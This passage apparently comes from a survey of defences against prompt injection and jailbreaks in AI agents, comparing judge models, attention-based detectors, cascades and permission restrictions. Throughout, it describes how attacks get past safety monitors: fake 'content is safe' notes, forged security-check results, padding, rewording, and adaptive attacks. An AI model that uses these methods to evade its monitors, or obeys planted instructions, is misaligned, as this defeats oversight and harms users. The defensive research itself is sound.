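| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 97% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 98% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 98% | 77% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 98% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | – | 30% | 52% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | – | – | 64% | – |

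The false-alarm figures look high partly because the harmless requests came from a set written to resemble the harmful ones. The injection test was easier because its harmless tool results had ordinary filler where the attack would have been, so a system could score well by flagging any instruction. The test therefore can't show whether the judges recognised an instruction's purpose. That would require matched negatives, which are harmless tool results containing similar instructions.

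Jev answered in 0.7 seconds, compared with 4 to 24 seconds for the LLM judges. It also resisted rewording better than some of them. One rewording turned a harmful request into a question about why someone might make it. GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of the requests it had previously blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol 54% and Jev 9%. Jev wasn't clearly right to keep blocking them, though, because explaining a motive does little harm. The GPT judges may have scored the answer the message asked for, while Jev scored the request mentioned inside it.

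Li and colleagues padded harmful requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text in three positions, and at most 5% of the blocked requests got through on any of the six judges. The judges did much better than most small guards did with short instructions in long contracts. However, the researchers call the null result weak. They meant to compare borderline cases with clear ones, but later found that their "borderline" group was further from the threshold than the other. A harmful request near the threshold might still get through when padded.

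### Judges that read messages meant for them

A judge follows instructions, so an attacker can try to instruct it through the text it examines. Biswas took about 210 attacks and added a note to each telling the classifier that the content was safe. The Qwen judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%, but the small guards' miss rates fell, from 68% to 19% for ProtectAI v2 and from 56% to 4% for Prompt Guard 2 86M. An order to the classifier is itself a conspicuous injection, of the kind these guards had learned to detect.

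Larger judges seem to resist crude orders. In the Jev comparison, telling the judge to ignore its question got nothing past any of the six. False evidence worked better on phishing emails, where no single clue is decisive. Fake results from earlier security checks made Jev miss up to 29% of the phishing emails it had flagged, and GPT-6 Astra 33%. The same kind of forgery never worked on Jev for harmful requests. A claim that an email was only a training example made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing it had caught, so a classifier that writes no free-form reasoning can also be misled.

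### Comparing an instruction with the task

Some detectors explicitly compare instructions in the input with the user's task. AlignSentinel, by Jia and colleagues, sorts inputs into three classes: those with an instruction that conflicts with the intended task, those with an instruction that supports it, and those with no relevant instruction. The grammar tool's advice to use active voice belongs in the second class. A detector with only two classes, "instruction" and "no instruction", would flag it.

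AlignSentinel classifies inputs using attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. It pairs every token of the input with every token of the higher-priority instruction, which is the user's request when the input is a tool output. Each pair has one weight per attention head in each layer, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives 1,024 weights per pair. A small network encodes each pair's weights, averages the results over all pairs, and predicts the class. Conflicting instructions tend to have lower attention weights on the user's request than the other two classes do.

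On indirect injections, the better version of AlignSentinel had a 1% false positive rate and missed 2% to 3% of attacks, averaged over eight subject areas. Training with three classes worked better than training with two on the same attention data. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples, so these figures may overstate the method's accuracy. On a separate benchmark, AlignSentinel made no errors on tool outputs but missed 4% to 10% of prompts that conflicted with an operator's rules.

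*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) uses a language model to detect injections without examining its internals. The model reduces the operator's prompt and the incoming text to tasks of two to five words each, such as "manage email" or "send access token". It then labels each incoming task as related or unrelated to the intended one, and a single unrelated task marks the input as an injection. Since the summary drops the original phrasing, a polite attack and a blunt one should be reduced to the same few words.

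PromptSleuth depends heavily on the quality of its summaries. On the developers' benchmark, the GPT-4.1-mini version missed almost no attacks but had a 14.5% FPR, mostly because it mistook task-like passages in the data for instructions. With GPT-5-mini, both error rates fell below 0.1%, though each check took about 14 seconds. On AgentDojo, the GPT-5-mini version had a 2.4% FPR and missed 3.4% of attacks.

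PromptSleuth is weak against attacks on the task the agent is already doing. In the refund case described earlier, the user wants a refund settled and the attacker plants text to get a larger one. Both reduce to "settle refund", so PromptSleuth would be unlikely to flag the attack. A detector for such cases has to check what the agent is about to do.

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) first uses attention to find the passages that most influenced the agent's next action. It then gives a judge those passages, the user's task, the proposed action and a list of written rules. For example, a rule might allow instructions from the person whose email the user asked the agent to act on. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time, compared with 22% without a defence, and the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell only from 73% to 71%.

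Picking out the influential passages also makes the payload a larger share of what the judge reads, because the judge sees only a few short extracts however long the document is. In a test on long government reports, one type of attack succeeded 86% of the time with no defence, 86% with Prompt Guard and 6% with AgentWatcher. However, the example rule has a weakness, because it would also trust anyone who takes over the trusted person's email account.

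### When a second filter helps

Operators can combine two filters in a cascade or a stack. A cascade acts only if both filters flag the input, which reduces false positives. A stack acts if either filter flags it, which raises recall but adds false positives. A fair test must therefore compare a stack with a single filter at the same total false positive rate.

Karne ran this test with the seven monitors from the explicitness study and the 344 harmful requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the requests.

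| Setup | FPR | Requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 1% | 153 |
| Best pair, each at its own 1% threshold | 1.8% | 108 |
| Best single monitor, looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair by averaged scores | 1% | 133 |
| All seven stacked | 1% | 184 |

At the same 1.8% false positive rate, the best pair and the single monitor differed by only eight requests. At a shared 1% rate, no pair beat the best single monitor when either score could trigger a flag, and only one of the 21 pairs did when the scores were averaged. Combining all seven monitors was worse than using one, because each needed a stricter threshold to keep their combined false positives within the limit.

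The other reason is that the monitors' misses overlap. The two best monitors missed 153 and 177 of the 344 requests. If those misses had been independent, about 79 requests would have got past both, but at least 108 got past both monitors in every pair.

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks against the full pipeline, with filters on both the request and the model's answer. They found that at least one filter could detect nearly every technique. This result is more hopeful than Karne's but does not necessarily contradict it, because the two studies counted different things.

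Xin and colleagues tested whether any filter could detect a technique, but did not hold the filters' combined false positive rate fixed. Ten filters that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless text would together flag up to 10% of it. Jailbreak techniques also tend to be conspicuous, with odd formats or elaborate role-play, whereas Karne's indirect requests read like ordinary questions. Karne's monitors screened only requests, but a softly worded question can still produce an openly harmful answer. Most of the 344 requests did draw harmful answers, so a filter on the output might well have caught many of them, though Karne did not test one.

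Layers are most useful when they examine different things. A second guard on the same prompt adds little, but a check on the answer or the proposed action can add much more. Decoding unusual text before classification, or using a retrained guard, may also help because it changes what a layer can recognise.

### Cascades in production

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, described by Cunningham and colleagues (2026), is a cascade in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The classifiers judge an answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look innocent by itself. The system also combines linear probes on the model's activations with separate classifiers.

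The first stage of a cascade can raise many false alarms without causing many refusals. If it flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the second stage wrongly confirms 1% of those, only 0.1% of harmless exchanges are refused. The first stage can therefore use a loose threshold, which keeps its recall high. Anthropic reports that the system refused 0.05% of production traffic and needed a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier reading every exchange. In more than 1,700 hours of testing by people trying to break it, nobody found one method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. These are the developer's own results, and they concern jailbreaks on a few dangerous subjects, so they provide little evidence about injections in documents.

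*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár et al., 2026) reports that existing probe designs generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones, a density problem Google DeepMind met when preparing probes for its Gemini models. New designs helped with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as multi-turn conversations. Pairing a probe with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy for the compute used, much as the cascade did for contracts.

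### Limits that better filters don't remove

Nearly all the recall figures come from fixed collections of attacks, but real attackers can change theirs after a failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that attacks adapted to a particular defence defeated most of the published defences they tested, including many for which almost no successful attacks had been reported. Liu therefore treats detectors' recall on agent benchmarks as an upper bound. Adapting an attack can also make it less effective, as Biswas's study showed with reworded attacks. When Jia and colleagues optimised attacks against AlignSentinel, it missed slightly more of them, but the altered attacks also worked much less often on the model.

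Computing power also limits filters. Fairoze and colleagues (2025) show that a filter that uses much less computing power than the model it protects can't catch everything, because the model can decode some inputs that the filter lacks the computing power to decode. More training data won't remove this limit. Checks later in the process partly avoid it, since an agent that has decoded a disguised instruction still has to carry it out through an ordinary command or payment.

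### Restricting the agent instead of recognising the attack

Detection is only one of the things that determine how much damage attacks do. If *a* is the number of attacks, *r* the guard's recall, *c* the share of missed attacks that the agent follows and *L* the average loss from each, then

expected loss = *a* · (1 − *r*) · *c* · *L*.

Wording can change *r* and *c*, while permissions limit *L*. If a guard with 80% recall screens 1,000 attacks and the agent follows a fifth of those that get through, 40 attacks succeed. If the agent can pay at most $50 without asking, and only once per task, those attacks cost at most $2,000. A style that evades the guard more often can raise the total by letting more attacks succeed, but each one can still cost at most $50.

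*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that separates untrusted text from planning. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. Another model reads the untrusted documents and extracts information, but it can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks each action against a policy.

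If a user asks the agent to summarise meeting notes and email the summary to a manager, the plan fixes the recipient before any model reads the notes. If the notes contain an instruction to send everything to a stranger, the model reading them may treat it as legitimate but cannot add a recipient. The policy depends on the user's request and the origin of the address, so rewording the notes doesn't help the attacker. In the GitHub experiment with 40 paraphrases, the outcome likewise depended on the authority of the instruction's location rather than its phrasing.

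The best test of such limits in these conditions gave a discouraging result, though it needs careful interpretation. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. The paper first compares five simple defences on tasks and attacks chosen because undefended agents did badly on them.

| Defence | Attacks that influenced the agent |
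|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 44.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing outside text | 41.9% |
| Marking where outside text begins and ends | 25.7% |
| Repeated reminder to follow only the user's task | 14.3% |

The comparison is rough because some defences ran on fewer tasks than others. The reminder worked well here, although a similar one lost all its benefit in Phan and colleagues' long passages. Repeating the INFUSE version after every tool output, close to the agent's next decision, may have helped. With the reminder, completion of ordinary tasks rose 42 points for one model and fell 17 for another.

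The researchers then added two kinds of restriction. One used CaMeL's policies, and the other was modeled on Progent, a system that allows an agent only the commands its task needs.

| Model | No restriction | CaMeL-style | Progent-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
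| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither restriction measurably reduced how often an injection changed what the agent decided to do. That measure includes attempts that failed, and a restriction acts after the agent has decided, so it could block every harmful command without lowering the figures. Progent's allowlist also cut task completion by about two thirds or more on three of the four models for which completion was measured.

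The CaMeL-style version also lacked CaMeL's separation, because the agent still read all the untrusted text and chose its own commands. The policy checked only those commands. Terminal agents are hard to restrict because they do everything through one tool. Several attacks edited a project's own settings, which an agent repairing that project may need permission to change. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to these adaptations. In the same study, Meta's SecAlign training, which teaches a model to ignore instructions in outside text, did lower the rate, from 25.8% to 11.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

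Restricting what an agent may do doesn't stop planted text from corrupting what it legitimately writes. Wang and colleagues point this out in defending AgentWatcher. A policy on recipients can't stop an injection that leaves the recipient unchanged but puts a fraudulent advertisement in the message. This is the main danger for an agent that reviews contracts, because its only action is to report what the contract says, and permissions can't separate a true report from a false one. Heimann and colleagues suggest checking each answer against the clause it cites, and they would rather have a guard alert a lawyer than block the review.
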